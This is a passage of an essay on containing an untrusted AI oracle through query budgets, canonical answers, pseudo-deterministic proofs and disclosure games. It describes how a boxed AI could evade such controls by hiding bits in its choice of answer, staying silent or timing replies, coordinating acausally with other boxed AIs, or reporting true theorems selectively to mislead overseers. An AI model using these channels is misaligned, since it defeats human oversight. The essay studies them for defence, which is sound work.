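The first question is whether any assignment satisfies the formula, and the answer is yes. The second is whether one does so with a true. The answer is again yes, so a stays true. The third is whether one does so with a and b both true. The answer is no, because the second part of the formula would then need c to be true and the third would need c to be false, so b is false. The fourth is whether one does so with a true, b false and c true. The answer is yes, which completes the assignment. Each question after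 the first settles one variable and halves the number of remaining assignments, so for a satisfiable formula with 20 variables, 20 further questions narrow about a million assignments down to one that satisfies it.

The method needs both the yes and the no answers to be correct. An untrusted AI behind an NP-Oracle could send the search down the wrong branch by not answering, so the essay uses interactive proofs here. The deliberator's own computer cannot withhold answers, and his questions go through the variables in a fixed order, so they always lead to the same assignment, called a *canonical answer*.

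If he doesn't know how long the solution is, he can first ask whether there is one shorter than 1,000 bits, then narrow down the length, and then ask for each bit in turn. The same approach works for any text that a formal definition picks out, including the text he most needs protection from. Earlier, he searched for the text that would leave a simulated copy of himself most certain that he had found the true ethics. Suppose he now wants an argument of 6,000 characters. At 8 bits a character, he can get it by asking 48,000 questions of the form "Is bit n of the winning text a 1?" At ten seconds a question, this takes less than six days. Every reply obeys the one-bit limit, and he ends up with the whole argument.

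So limiting the length of each answer is ineffective unless the total is also limited. The *query budget* is the number of answer bits the deliberator may receive over the whole deliberation, and his *transcript* is the full sequence of answers. A budget of 1,000 bits would cut the argument off after 125 characters.

The budget has to cover everyone who can talk to him. Otherwise 48 colleagues could each ask 1,000 questions and assemble the argument together. In a design like QACI, where one day's answer can lead to another day's question, the budget also has to carry over from one interval to the next. It doesn't have to count bits that stay inside the machine, so a program that consults the oracle a billion times and then shows him one bit uses only one bit of the budget.

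How long an answer takes can also carry information. For a boxed AI, the essay suggests releasing the verdict only after a fixed time and treating a late answer as no answer. Christiano's deliberator can't tell a second of computing from a billion years, because his state of mind moves from *h* to *h′* only when the computer has finished. But if a computation never finishes, his deliberation ends without a result.

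### What ten bits can settle

Counting bits limits how much the deliberator reads, but it is a poor measure of how useful those bits are to him. Gasarch's *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries* begins with the problem of finding out which of 1,000 programs ever stop. Asking a *halting oracle*, which reports whether a given program stops, about each program would take 1,000 questions, but ten are enough. Beigel, Hay and Owings discovered this independently in the early 1980s.

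Ten questions are also enough to find out which of up to 1,023 programs halt. For each number i, a program P_i runs all 1,023 side by side and stops as soon as i of them have stopped. Asking the oracle whether P_512 halts therefore shows whether at least 512 of the programs halt. If they do, the next question is about P_768, and otherwise it is about P_256. The number that halt is between 0 and 1,023, and each answer halves the 1,024 possibilities, so ten answers determine it. If the number is 783, the unlimited computer runs all the programs side by side until 783 have stopped, and the other 240 never will.

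The ten bits are so valuable because the computer could already detect every program that halts and only needed a point at which to stop running the others. The count provides that point. The longest running time among the halting programs would also work, but that number could be far too long to write down.

Knowing which programs halt would settle open problems such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test the even numbers in order and stop at the first counterexample, so the conjecture is true if and only if the program runs forever. Ten bits could settle 1,023 open problems of this kind.

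Under a strict filter, the deliberator would type the count given by those ten bits into a new program, and the machine would work out all 1,023 answers, but he would need more bits to read any of them. He could read the answer for the one conjecture that mattered to him, or have the machine use all 1,023 answers in a later calculation and show him only the outcome.

If the count is too high, the computer waits forever for another program to halt, and if it is too low, the computer stops early and may wrongly conclude that a program never halts. Gasarch proves that the saving always brings a risk of waiting forever, because any procedure that always finishes, even when the replies are wrong, needs at least *n* questions for *n* programs, whichever oracle it uses. Suppose such a procedure needed only *n* − 1. Without consulting the oracle, a program could try every combination of replies and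 list the patterns of halting and not halting that the procedure might report, of which there are at most 2^(*n*−1). There are 2^*n* possible patterns, so some are missing. One could then write *n* programs that each compute this list, find the first missing pattern, and halt or loop so as to produce it. The procedure would get these programs wrong. A deliberator who wants to be sure that his terminal won't hang if the oracle errs would therefore need 1,023 questions instead of ten.

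Ten questions are also not enough for 1,024 programs in general. There are then 1,025 possible counts, one more than ten bits can distinguish, so no other method or oracle can avoid this limit. According to Kummer's *A proof of Beigel's cardinality conjecture* (1992), Beigel proved more generally in 1986 that no algorithm can answer 2^*n* simultaneous questions about an undecidable set by putting *n* questions to any oracle. Beigel calls this the Nonspeedup Theorem in his dissertation, *Query-limited Reducibilities* (1987).

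In the halting example, the deliberator chooses each question after seeing the reply to the one before. Gasarch shows that if the deliberator has to write down all the questions in advance, even 999 halting questions can't determine which of 1,000 programs halt. If the oracle instead reported the binary digits of the number of programs that halt, the deliberator could ask for all ten digits at once. The number of questions needed thus depends on how the oracle's information is arranged, as well as on how much information it has.

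This matters for the halting instruction that a reader in 2012 wanted to add to T, alongside a time limit on every program. Each use of the instruction would count as one step, so the deliberator could recover results that the time limit would otherwise deny him. Suppose a program would stop after a trillion years, but the limit is a million. He can modify the program so that it halts only if the first bit of the original's output is 1, then ask whether the modified version ever halts. He can do the same for each later bit. The time limit is still needed because the instruction works for ordinary programs but can't always determine whether a program that uses the instruction itself will stop.

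The reader conceded that this would make U harder for the outer AI to reason about, though not by much compared with the difficulty already there. The addition was meant to stop the deliberator's terminal from hanging, but it would also give him answers that no program could produce. Without it, he could never get a general method for telling which programs run forever, however long he computed.

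### How many questions an efficient user needs

The halting example works because there is no limit on how long the computer can wait. Complexity theorists usually study a user who must finish in polynomial time and can ask a SAT oracle only a limited number of questions. Suppose such a user has three formulas and learns from two questions that exactly two of them are satisfiable. Two questions would be enough to determine which of three programs halt, but here the count doesn't help much, because finding the satisfying assignments could take an exponential search that the user doesn't have time for.

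Chang and Squire, in *Bounded Query Functions with Limited Output Bits*, explain why no other method is likely to help. An efficient procedure with two yes/no questions can produce only four outputs, but three formulas have eight possible patterns. If those four outputs always included the right pattern, P would equal NP. P is the class of yes/no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, so this would mean that any yes/no question whose certificates are quick to check is also quick to answer. Almost nobody expects this, though nobody has ruled it out.

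The number of questions also gives a way to compare hard problems. Chang (1999), in *Bounded Queries, Approximations and the Boolean Hierarchy*, recounts how Krentel used it in 1988 on two of them. One is finding the size of the largest *clique* in a network, meaning the largest group whose members are all directly connected to one another. In a network of 1,000 people, the size lies between 1 and 1,000, so ten questions such as "Is there a clique of at least 500?" will find it. In general, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the size of the network. The other is finding the length of the shortest tour a travelling salesman can make through a set of towns. Distances can be very large numbers, and if those between 1,000 towns may add up to as much as 2^1000, finding the shortest length by halving the range of possible lengths with each question can take about 1,000 questions.

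These questions reveal only the size of the largest clique. To learn who belongs to a largest clique, the user can ask of each of the 1,000 people in turn whether some largest clique contains that person and everyone chosen so far. Finding the size takes ten bits, and finding the members takes up to 1,000 more.

Rougher answers take fewer questions. Chang, Gasarch and Lund (1997) show that about log₂(log_*k* *n*) questions are enough to estimate the size of the largest clique in a network of *n* people to within a factor of *k*. With 65,536 people, finding the exact size takes 16 questions. An estimate to within a factor of two takes only four, because the questions only have to identify which of 16 ranges the size falls in (1 to 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 8, and so on). They also prove that, unless P = NP, an efficient user can't save more than a constant number of questions, whatever oracle it uses.

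When a user needs only a one-bit result, choosing each question after seeing the earlier replies can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Beigel (1991), in *Bounded queries to SAT and the Boolean hierarchy*, compared these *adaptive* questions with *parallel* ones, which the user must write down in advance. For a one-bit result, *k* adaptive SAT questions are exactly as powerful as 2^*k* − 1 parallel ones. The easy direction is showing that the parallel questions can replace the adaptive ones. With two adaptive questions, for example, the first reply determines which of two possible second questions the user asks, so the user can ask all three in advance and ignore the one that turns out not to be needed.

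The other direction uses what Beigel calls a "mind-change" technique. Suppose the final bit depends on which of three formulas are satisfiable. The user first works out what the bit would be if none of them were. Satisfying assignments then turn up, for one formula at a time or for several together, and the user updates the bit after each discovery. The bit can flip at most three times. If the greatest number of flips that any order of discoveries could produce is even, the final bit is the same as the first, and if it is odd, the final bit is the opposite. (If this gave the wrong bit, discovering the remaining assignments would cause one more flip, so the number would not have been the greatest.) The SAT oracle can answer whether at least two flips are possible, since the assignments and their order form a certificate. Two adaptive questions of this kind therefore determine whether the greatest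 number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and so determine the final bit.

With a longer result, the advantage seems to disappear. For three bits, two adaptive questions can't always match three parallel ones unless P = NP, for the counting reason given above. That argument doesn't apply to two bits, because two replies allow four outputs. Chang and Squire studied this case and constructed a problem in which a user can get either bit with two adaptive questions. If the user could always get both bits with the same two questions, the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems above NP, would have only a few levels. Most theorists believe it has infinitely many.

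### What survives without a time limit

The results that depend on P ≠ NP all concern a user who must finish in polynomial time. An unlimited computer can solve SAT by trying every assignment, so these results don't restrict it. If one final bit depends on a billion decidable questions, the deliberator can write a program that answers them all internally and shows him the result, so he doesn't have to split the decision into parts and use up a question on each.

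Cliques and tours still differ, now in how many bits the deliberator needs to read the answer. The computer finds both numbers without help, but he needs ten bits to read a number up to 1,000 and about 1,000 bits to read one up to 2^1000. The number of bits depends on the length of the answer he wants, and the difficulty of finding it no longer matters. So a rough estimate still takes fewer bits than an exact figure.

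The counting argument still holds in full. Gasarch proves that someone can compute a function with *n* questions to some oracle exactly when there are 2^*n* ordinary programs such that, for every input, at least one of them gives the right value. The replies only select one of the 2^*n* candidates. This result holds however long the programs run, and a similar one holds for the deliberator. Once H, its starting state and the filter are fixed, his next question depends only on the replies so far. A budget of *B* bits therefore allows at most 2^*B* complete transcripts, and everything in his conclusion beyond the choice among them has to come from his own thinking.

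Gasarch proves that for every undecidable oracle, including the halting oracle, and for every *n*, there is a function that someone can compute with *n* + 1 questions but not with *n*. For some artificial oracles, one question is as good as any number when the user wants only a yes or no at the end, but no undecidable oracle has this property for longer answers. A deliberator with a halting instruction would therefore have a use for one more yes/no answer, however many he was already allowed.

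## Choosing among many correct answers

A query budget counts every bit the deliberator reads, regardless of what determined it. If a question has only one correct answer, a supplier who must answer correctly has no choice about those bits. If it has several, someone or something must pick one, and a checker that tests only for correctness will accept any of them. An early forum proposal for running a hostile AI inside an encrypted computation would allow people to look at a unique answer that a program had verified, but warned that if a problem had several solutions, the AI could influence people by choosing which one to give them.

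*Choice leakage* is influence exerted by picking one correct answer among several. If a question has *M* correct answers, whoever picks one can send up to log₂ *M* bits through the choice. Two correct answers allow one bit, four allow two, and a single correct answer allows none.

One example is a formula with 20 variables in ten pairs that is true when exactly one variable in each pair is true. For a pair a and b, it contains the parts (a or b) and (not a or not b). Each pair allows two choices, so the formula has 2^10 = 1,024 satisfying assignments. An AI that supplies one of them can send at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits through its choice. The second value in each pair adds no information because the first determines it. In an alphabet of 32 symbols each letter takes five bits, so the assignment can spell "NO" and still satisfy the formula, although an AI that chose randomly for each pair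 would send no message.

A choice among correct answers can do harm even if nobody decodes a message from it. This counts against one forum participant's view that hidden messages matter only if someone outside can find and interpret them, in which case a filter could find them too. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2020) describes a central authority that chooses a prime number for everyone's encryption. Many primes meet the requirements, and the authority could pick one for which it knows a *trapdoor*, a secret that lets it break the encryption. Users would be exposed just by using the number. An AI that can predict the deliberator could similarly try all 1,024 assignments on a model of him and submit the one with the effect it wants. If one assignment in 1,000 would happen to make him drop a good idea, the AI can expect to find one.

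### The room in a proof text

The five-line proof that the sum of two even numbers is even gives the prover more choices than this formula does. The theorem fixes the letters x and y, but the prover may use any two of the other 24 letters for a and b, which gives 24 · 23 = 552 possibilities. The first three lines don't depend on one another, so they can come in any of six orders. That makes 3,312 valid versions of the proof, or between 11 and 12 bits.

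Longer proofs leave the prover far more choices. Twenty lemmas that don't depend on one another can be put in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, which is 61 bits even before counting the choice of names. There is also no limit to the detours a prover can add. For example, a prover can spell "NO" by inserting the unused line 2·14 + 2·15 = 2·(14 + 15), a correct instance of the axiom in the short proof, because N and O are the 14th and 15th letters of the alphabet.

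In the earlier example, the deliberator needed 48,000 yes/no questions to extract a persuasive argument of 6,000 characters. If each line of a proof leaked one bit, a proof of 48,000 lines could hold the same argument. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 270 times that long.

Tidying removes some of this freedom. A program can rename variables in order of appearance, sort lines whose order doesn't matter, and delete unused lines. A contributor to the same forum discussion recommended sorting and similar methods for outputs that differ only in such superficial ways. Where tidying is too hard, he would keep the solution in the box and only let people ask it questions, after proving that the replies don't depend on which version the box holds.

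But two proofs can also differ in their central idea, and sorting cannot turn one into the other. The contributor accepted that most practical problems have many solutions that behave differently. For these, he wanted to prove an upper limit on the leak, perhaps two bits a day, or make the box choose at random and bound how far its choices could differ from an unbiased selection. He expected the computing time to grow too fast to reduce the leak to zero. Even a leak of one bit per sentence adds up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 sentences.

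### One answer fixed in advance

The contributor's easiest case was an output that is provably unique as well as provably correct, which leaves no room for a hidden message. Requiring a canonical answer creates this case artificially, because the rule accepts only one answer even when the question has many correct ones. Then *M* = 1 and the leak is log₂ 1 = 0.

For the formula with ten pairs, the rule could be to write 1 for true and 0 for false and take the satisfying assignment that comes first in alphabetical order. With each a listed just before its b, that is 01 repeated ten times. For a theorem, the rule could be to take the shortest accepted proof, and the alphabetically first if several are equally short. The deliberator's computer can go through all strings in that order and print the first that the checker accepts. The result contains no detours, since removing them would make a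 shorter proof. (If the checker has a flaw, the result may be a fake, but no one will have chosen which fake.)

The rule must be fixed before anyone with an interest in the answer can influence it. Suppose the AI chooses the order of the formula's variables. If it lists b before a in one of the pairs, the alphabetically first assignment makes a true instead of b. By choosing the order within each pair, the AI can make any of the 1,024 assignments come first, so it again controls ten bits. The deliberator should therefore choose the ordering and the encoding himself, preferably before he knows what he will ask.

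### Proving that an answer is the canonical one

People with ordinary computers can quickly check that an assignment satisfies a formula, but they usually can't check that no earlier assignment does. An untrusted AI could give them the fifth satisfying assignment and call it the first. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, 2017) studied how a powerful prover could convince a much weaker verifier that an answer is canonical.

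In their definition of a *pseudo-deterministic interactive proof*, the verifier works in polynomial time and uses randomness. Every input *x* that has a solution also has a canonical solution *s(x)*, and the protocol must meet these conditions:

- An honest prover can make the verifier output *s(x)* with probability at least 2/3.
- Whatever a prover does, the verifier outputs either *s(x)* or a rejection with probability at least 2/3.
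- If *x* has no solution, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, again whatever the prover does.

An ordinary interactive proof for such a problem only has to stop a dishonest prover from passing off a wrong solution, but here the protocol also stops it from substituting a different correct one. The verifier can improve on the 2/3 probability by repeating the exchange. If it runs the protocol 300 times and accepts an answer only when more than half of the runs produce it, a wrong answer gets through less than once in ten million attempts. Watson (2026), in *Pseudodeterminism and MA != NP^BPP in Communication Complexity*, counts this as a benefit of canonical answers in general. When a program may return any of many solutions, 300 successful runs might return 300 different ones, with no majority.

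The main example in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper is *graph isomorphism*. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and an isomorphism is a way of matching the points of one graph to those of another so that the links match too. For example, suppose one square has corners A, B, C and D in order around the edge, and another has corners 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first square has four rotations, each with or without a flip, so there are eight isomorphisms, and a prover that picks one can leak three bits through its choice. The alphabetically first isomorphism matches A to 1, B to 2, C to 3 and D to 4.

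The verifier can find that isomorphism itself if the prover sends any isomorphism and a description of all the symmetries of the first graph. For the square, combining the isomorphism with each of the eight symmetries produces all eight isomorphisms, and the verifier keeps the first. A large graph can have too many symmetries to list, so the verifier instead goes through the points in order, matching each to the lowest-numbered point still possible. It ends with the same isomorphism whichever isomorphism and description the prover sent.

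This works only if the prover reports every symmetry. If it reported only the four rotations and not the flips, the verifier could reach only half of the isomorphisms, and the prover would regain one bit by choosing which half. The verifier therefore has to test claims that a symmetry does not exist. Suppose the prover denies that any symmetry keeps A in place and moves B to D. The verifier makes two copies of the square and colours A red in both, then colours B blue in one and D blue in the other. It secretly picks one copy, scrambles the labels, and asks the prover which copy it was. If the prover were right, it could always tell the two apart. But a flip turns one into the other, so the prover can only guess, and the probability of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million.

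The verifier can run all of these tests at once, so the number of rounds doesn't grow with the size of the graphs. The prover only has to be able to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic, so it doesn't need unlimited computing power.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a search problem has a constant-round proof of a canonical answer exactly when an efficient user could find a solution by asking an oracle certain yes/no questions. These must be questions for which a prover can prove either reply in a constant number of rounds. If the canonical proof exists, the user can ask for the canonical answer bit by bit. Conversely, the prover can work out every question the user would ask and prove all the replies together, which leaves it no choice over the final answer.

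### What uniqueness costs an efficient user

A prover can show that an assignment is the alphabetically first to satisfy a formula by proving that no earlier one does. The exchange about sums from the previous section can establish this, and the prover needs only a polynomial amount of memory. But the exchange takes one round per variable, so the number of rounds grows with the formula. Goemans and colleagues point out that if the number of rounds has no fixed limit, every problem with an ordinary interactive proof also has a pseudo-deterministic one, because IP = PSPACE.

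A constant number of rounds is probably not enough. SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that an efficient translation turns every other problem in NP into it. If any NP-complete problem had a constant-round protocol for canonical solutions, Goldwasser and colleagues show, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Their proof in effect sets up a tournament between formulas:

1. Given two formulas, take the canonical proof that at least one of them is satisfiable. It contains a satisfying assignment for one of the two, and that formula wins. An unsatisfiable formula can never beat a satisfiable one.
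2. Among the satisfiable formulas of a given length, at least one loses to about half of the others, since every match has one winner and one loser. Put it on a list, set aside the formulas that beat it, and repeat with the rest.
3. For formulas *n* bits long, about *n* repetitions produce a list such that every satisfiable formula beats at least one formula on it.
4. A formula that loses to everything on the list must therefore be unsatisfiable.

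Given the list, a short record of these matches would show that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and few theorists believe that every unsatisfiable formula has such a short certificate. The argument depends on uniqueness. If a prover could choose between proofs when both formulas in a match are satisfiable, it could always present the proof for the formula on the list, so a satisfiable formula could lose every match.

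For easier problems, the amount of computation needed can be modest. Goemans and colleagues look for *doubly-efficient* proofs, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does less work than the best known method for finding any solution. One example is finding three numbers in a list that add up to 0. In the list −5, −3, 1, 2, 4, both −5 + 1 + 4 and −3 + 1 + 2 qualify, and the prover must give the first. Finding a triple among *n* numbers takes roughly *n*² steps, but the verifier needs only about *n*^1.5. For a million numbers, that is about a thousand times less work, ignoring smaller factors.

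Another example is *linear programming*, such as finding the most profitable production plan given limited materials. Several plans may be equally profitable, so the protocol changes the problem slightly to leave only one of them as the best. The prover then supplies that plan and a second set of numbers, which the verifier uses to check that no other plan is better. With *d* variables and constraints, the verifier needs about *d*² steps, while the fastest known method for solving the problem takes about *d*^2.37.

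Without a prover, finding a canonical answer can take much more work than finding a correct one. Watson proves that the gap can be exponential when two people each hold part of the input and want to exchange as few bits as possible. He first explains the idea with a program that reads single bits of a long string. Suppose the string has a million bits and the program must report which half contains the ones. If one half has at least a third of a million ones and the other has none, only one answer is correct. For every other string, either answer is acceptable. When only one answer is correct, a program that reads a random position in each half will find a one at least two times in three, so a few tries are enough.

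For every string where both "left" and "right" are acceptable, a canonical program must also give one of them with probability at least 2/3. Watson's argument shows that it would have to inspect more than 50,000 bits. We start with a string of zeros and suppose that its canonical answer is "right". If the program inspects only 50,000 bits, the left half always has a zero that it inspects less than a third of the time. Changing that zero to a one leaves the probability of "right" above 1/3. But a canonical program never gives an answer with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, so the probability must still be at least 2/3. We can repeat this until the left half contains a third of a million ones. The program still answers "right" with probability at least 2/3, although the right half contains no ones.

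*Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026) shows that even for quantum computers, some problems have no efficient algorithm that always returns the same answer. It also describes a task where an ordinary randomized program easily finds some answer, but a quantum computer can return the same answer every time exponentially faster than an ordinary computer can.

The deliberator bears none of these costs, because his computer can simply try every possible answer in order.

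### Silence and delay

In a pseudo-deterministic proof, the prover can still choose whether the verifier outputs the canonical answer or rejects. The essay on boxed AI treats this as a potentially fatal obstacle. Suppose engineers plan to ask for a machine of type A, then type B if they get no answer, then type C. The AI could give the canonical design for each, but it stays silent about A and B because it wants them to build C. Although each type has only one canonical design, the AI has chosen among three machines, which conveys about 1.6 bits. Over 100 questions there are 2^100 patterns of answers and silences, so it could send up to 100 bits, much as someone can mislead by choosing which true facts to report.

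People can stop using an AI they suspect of withholding answers, or try several AIs on questions of different difficulty and look for suspicious failures. But they can't recognise a suspicious failure unless they know how hard the question was. The essay also mentions that an AI might use acausal reasoning to decide when to withhold answers, in which case AIs in separate boxes might withhold answers to the same questions without communicating, because each expects the others to reason as it does.

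Another precaution is to write the whole plan of questions in advance, including what to ask after each possible reply or silence. The AI can still send just as many bits, but its silence can lead people only to outcomes they have already considered and accepted. According to the essay, though, nobody may be able to write such a plan for a project ambitious enough to be worth the trouble.

The deliberator can also convey information by choosing when to answer, unless people release every answer at a fixed time. If an answer can arrive in any second of a 1,024-second window (about 17 minutes), its timing can carry ten bits.

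When the deliberator runs a plain enumeration, no agent is involved who could refuse or delay. If he instead asks an agent inside the machine to find the answer, such as a colleague from a simulated world, the agent can refuse or delay by claiming to have failed. The deliberator can then run the enumeration himself, if he can state formally what he wanted.

### When the question does the selecting

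Suppose the deliberator asks for the shortest text that would convince a simulated copy of him that it contains the true ethics, with ties broken alphabetically. This is a canonical answer that no agent supplies, and every correct computer would print the same text. The choice leakage is therefore zero, but the text may still corrupt him.

Whether he gets a sound argument or a trick depends on which is more common among the texts that convince him. In the earlier example, one in 2^1000 of the texts of 1,000 characters convinced him by trickery. If only one in 2^1100 is a sound argument, tricks outnumber sound arguments by 2^100 to one, and the first convincing text is almost certainly a trick. If sound arguments are more common, he will probably get one. Nobody knows which is more common for any real person. Putting short texts first probably makes a trick more likely, because a correct account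 of ethics may need a whole book while a trick may need only a page.

His earlier search, for the *most* convincing text, is riskier still, because a trick can win it even if tricks are rare.

The same danger arises when the answer is a program. Suppose he asks for the first program that gets a perfect score on some test of usefulness. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analyses *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a neural network that is itself an optimizer. An enumeration could also return a program of this kind, with an aim that agrees with the test only while the test lasts. The essay on boxed AI similarly concedes that the algorithms its oracle would find might be unsafe in the way that any algorithm selected for its score might be, although the oracle had no choice and so couldn't have picked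 them for their malice.

### Siren worlds

The thought experiment in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014) begins with an evil AI under strict control. The AI designs future worlds and shows them to people, who may inspect them however they like and approve one. It must answer honestly and carry out exactly what they approve, so it can do harm only through the worlds it chooses to show. It looks for a *siren world*, one that seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering. A whole future is too complicated for any inspection to cover fully, so the AI has many places to hide the suffering.

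So far this is choice leakage on an enormous scale. But Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. Siren worlds are still possible worlds, so people who search all possible worlds for the one that looks best may find a siren world even though nobody built it. He says Christiano's proposal inspired the idea.

Even if no world hides anything terrible, such a search favours *marketing worlds*, which do everything possible to look good but may be poor places to live. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for the best score on some scale of human happiness. One looks after people who are independent and happy, and the other controls puppets, which it can make do anything or appear to feel anything. The puppets will probably score higher. Adding more stages of inspection doesn't solve the problem, because the search then finds whatever passes them all.

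Armstrong proposes searching less hard. People could pick at random from the worlds that seem acceptable or, as a reader suggested, take the first one they find. Or they could consider only the outcomes of 25 real yes/no decisions, which gives 2^25 (about 33 million) worlds. To see why this might help, suppose that one world in a million is acceptable, that one in a trillion is a siren world, and that siren worlds look better than all the others. Searching every world for the best-looking one returns a siren world. Picking at random from the worlds that seem acceptable returns a siren world about one time in a million. If the 33 million worlds were a random sample, they would include about 33 acceptable worlds and almost certainly no siren world.

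"The first acceptable one" is also a canonical answer if the deliberator has fixed the search order, so he can combine uniqueness with a weaker search. That is better than either alone, but it relies on bad worlds being rare among those that pass. One commenter doubted that they are, because many futures contain an AI whose designers almost got its goals right, and such futures may look excellent and be far more common than good ones. Armstrong found this interesting and didn't dispute it. Another participant objected that accepting worlds that look less good doesn't make them better in any other respect. This is true, so a weaker search avoids the worst results without aiming at good ones.

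A further objection applies even to very small searches. Suppose someone is deciding which shoelace to tie first, and inspects each resulting future through an image of a random place on Earth. In one future, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has covered the planet with billboards that give a persuasive argument for building it, along with instructions. The inspector reads a billboard and builds the AI. A yes/no filter would keep the deliberator from seeing the billboard. But if he has a simulated copy of himself inspect the futures and report one bit, the copy reads the billboard and is persuaded, so the bit reflects the copy's corrupted judgment.

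Years later, a reader asked Armstrong whether the lesson was to model one's uncertainty and preferences carefully rather than to avoid optimization. He largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimizing might still be useful.

Canonical answers deal with the evil AI of the original story but not with the search that continues after Armstrong removes it. To see which danger he faces, the deliberator can first imagine that the answer came from a supplier who wants something different. A canonical answer would stay the same. He can then imagine that the question is about a reader with different blind spots. The first satisfying assignment of a formula would also stay the same, but the first convincing text may change completely, because that question depends on the reader's weaknesses.

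## Choosing which truths to report

A canonical answer protects the deliberator only once he has chosen the question. Often he won't know what to ask, and will want a helper, such as a program, a simulated colleague or a copy of himself, to study a subject and tell him what matters. A proof filter that releases statements together with their verdicts lets the helper do this. Everything that reaches him is then true, but the helper chooses which truths he sees.

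Suppose he is considering a program that would govern his simulated community for a century, and a helper sends him ten theorems about it. Each one takes a different starting population and states that, after a century under the program, everybody is alive, healthy and opposed to replacing it. The proof checker accepts all ten, and he concludes that the program governs well. The helper doesn't send an eleventh theorem it has proved, which states that in all ten cases the program alters the mind of anyone who begins to want it replaced. The ten theorems are true, but the eleventh shows that his conclusion is wrong.

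A better proof checker wouldn't help, because a checker examines only the proofs it receives, and these are all valid. A yes/no filter has the same weakness if the helper chooses which questions the oracle answers. A helper that picks ten of 1,000 proved theorems has about 78 bits of choice. It doesn't need to hide a message in its selection, because it can persuade the deliberator with the theorems themselves.

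### How scepticism can force disclosure

Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, usually with a salesman instead of a helper. In a *disclosure game*, one party has evidence and may withhold any of it, but can't lie. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman whose commission grows with the quantity he sells. The salesman may report his evidence about the product exactly, vaguely or not at all. Milgrom proved that under certain conditions he reveals everything relevant to the buyer's decision, even if it is unfavourable.

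To see why, suppose that quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and that the salesman can either prove the number or stay silent:

1. If every salesman stayed silent, buyers would expect the average quality, 3. A salesman with a 4 or a 5 does better by proving it, so he speaks.
2. Silence now means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. A salesman with a 3 therefore speaks too.
3. Silence now means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so a salesman with a 2 speaks.
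4. Only a salesman with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking, and buyers know exactly what his silence means.

Economists call this process *unraveling*. Milgrom's own proof is shorter and also covers vague reports. The salesman can always report exactly what he knows, so he will be vague only if a vague report leaves the buyer at least as optimistic as the exact one would. The buyer is therefore never too pessimistic given the evidence. But a buyer who interprets reports correctly can't be too optimistic on average, so if he is never too pessimistic, he is never too optimistic either. For example, if a salesman says only that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer infers that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument.

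A deliberator who reads this way would notice that the ten theorems don't explain why nobody wants the program replaced. He would assume the worst and reject it, since a helper that could prove something reassuring on that point would have done so. The result depends on several conditions, however:

- The buyer can verify whatever the salesman reports.
- The buyer knows which way the salesman wants to push him.
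- The buyer knows what evidence the salesman has, or can at least tell when he is withholding some.
- Reporting costs nothing, and the buyer can take in all of it.
- The buyer draws the right conclusion from silence, and the salesman expects him to.

A proof checker guarantees only the first. The fourth fails as soon as the deliberator has a query budget. In Milgrom's analysis of this case, the buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of evidence, and there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one he was shown.

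A deliberator who knows he is reading the ten best of 1,000 results can therefore still learn from them. But Milgrom assumed that, for a product of given quality, the pieces of evidence are independent draws of the same kind, like repeated measurements. The eleventh theorem is different because it changes what the other ten mean. Assuming that the other 990 results are mediocre would not lead the deliberator to suspect that this theorem exists.

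### When the sender may know nothing

Managers often keep quiet about their firms' prospects, although unraveling suggests they shouldn't be able to. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why they are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, which would change the firm's price but not its future earnings. Economists associate his paper with the explanation that investors don't know whether a silent manager has a forecast to release.

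The salesman example shows how this stops the unraveling. Suppose that half of all salesmen have no evidence. In ten typical cases, five salesmen know nothing, and their products have an average quality of 3. The other five can prove qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the ones with a 1 and a 2 stay silent too, the seven silent salesmen's products have a total quality of 15 + 3 = 18, or about 2.57 each. The salesmen with a 1 and a 2 gain by hiding, but the one with a 3 still does better by speaking, so the unraveling stops there. The buyer reasons correctly, but he overestimates the two worst products and underestimates the average quality of the products whose salesmen know nothing.

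*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same pattern for a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. When the test shows low quality, the seller stays silent and passes for someone whose test was inconclusive. In such settings, some information always stays hidden in equilibrium.

The deliberator has one advantage over the buyer. If he thinks to ask whether the program altered anyone's mind, and can define this formally, his own computer can check all ten runs, so he doesn't have to interpret the helper's silence. Silence is dangerous only on subjects he hasn't thought of, where he has no particular fact to assume the worst about and can't tell whether the helper has considered the subject either. If he assumed that every report left out something terrible, he would reject them all, including the honest ones.

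### The prosecutor's test

A reporter can control what a reader learns by omitting facts or by choosing what to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) considered a prosecutor who must report the full result of his investigation but can choose which investigation to run. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad. The prosecutor only wants convictions. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

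Without any evidence the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. A perfect test would lead her to convict 30%. The prosecutor can do better with a test that always reports "guilty" for guilty defendants and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the arithmetic is:

1. All 30 guilty defendants get the result "guilty".
2. Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 also get "guilty" and 40 get "innocent".
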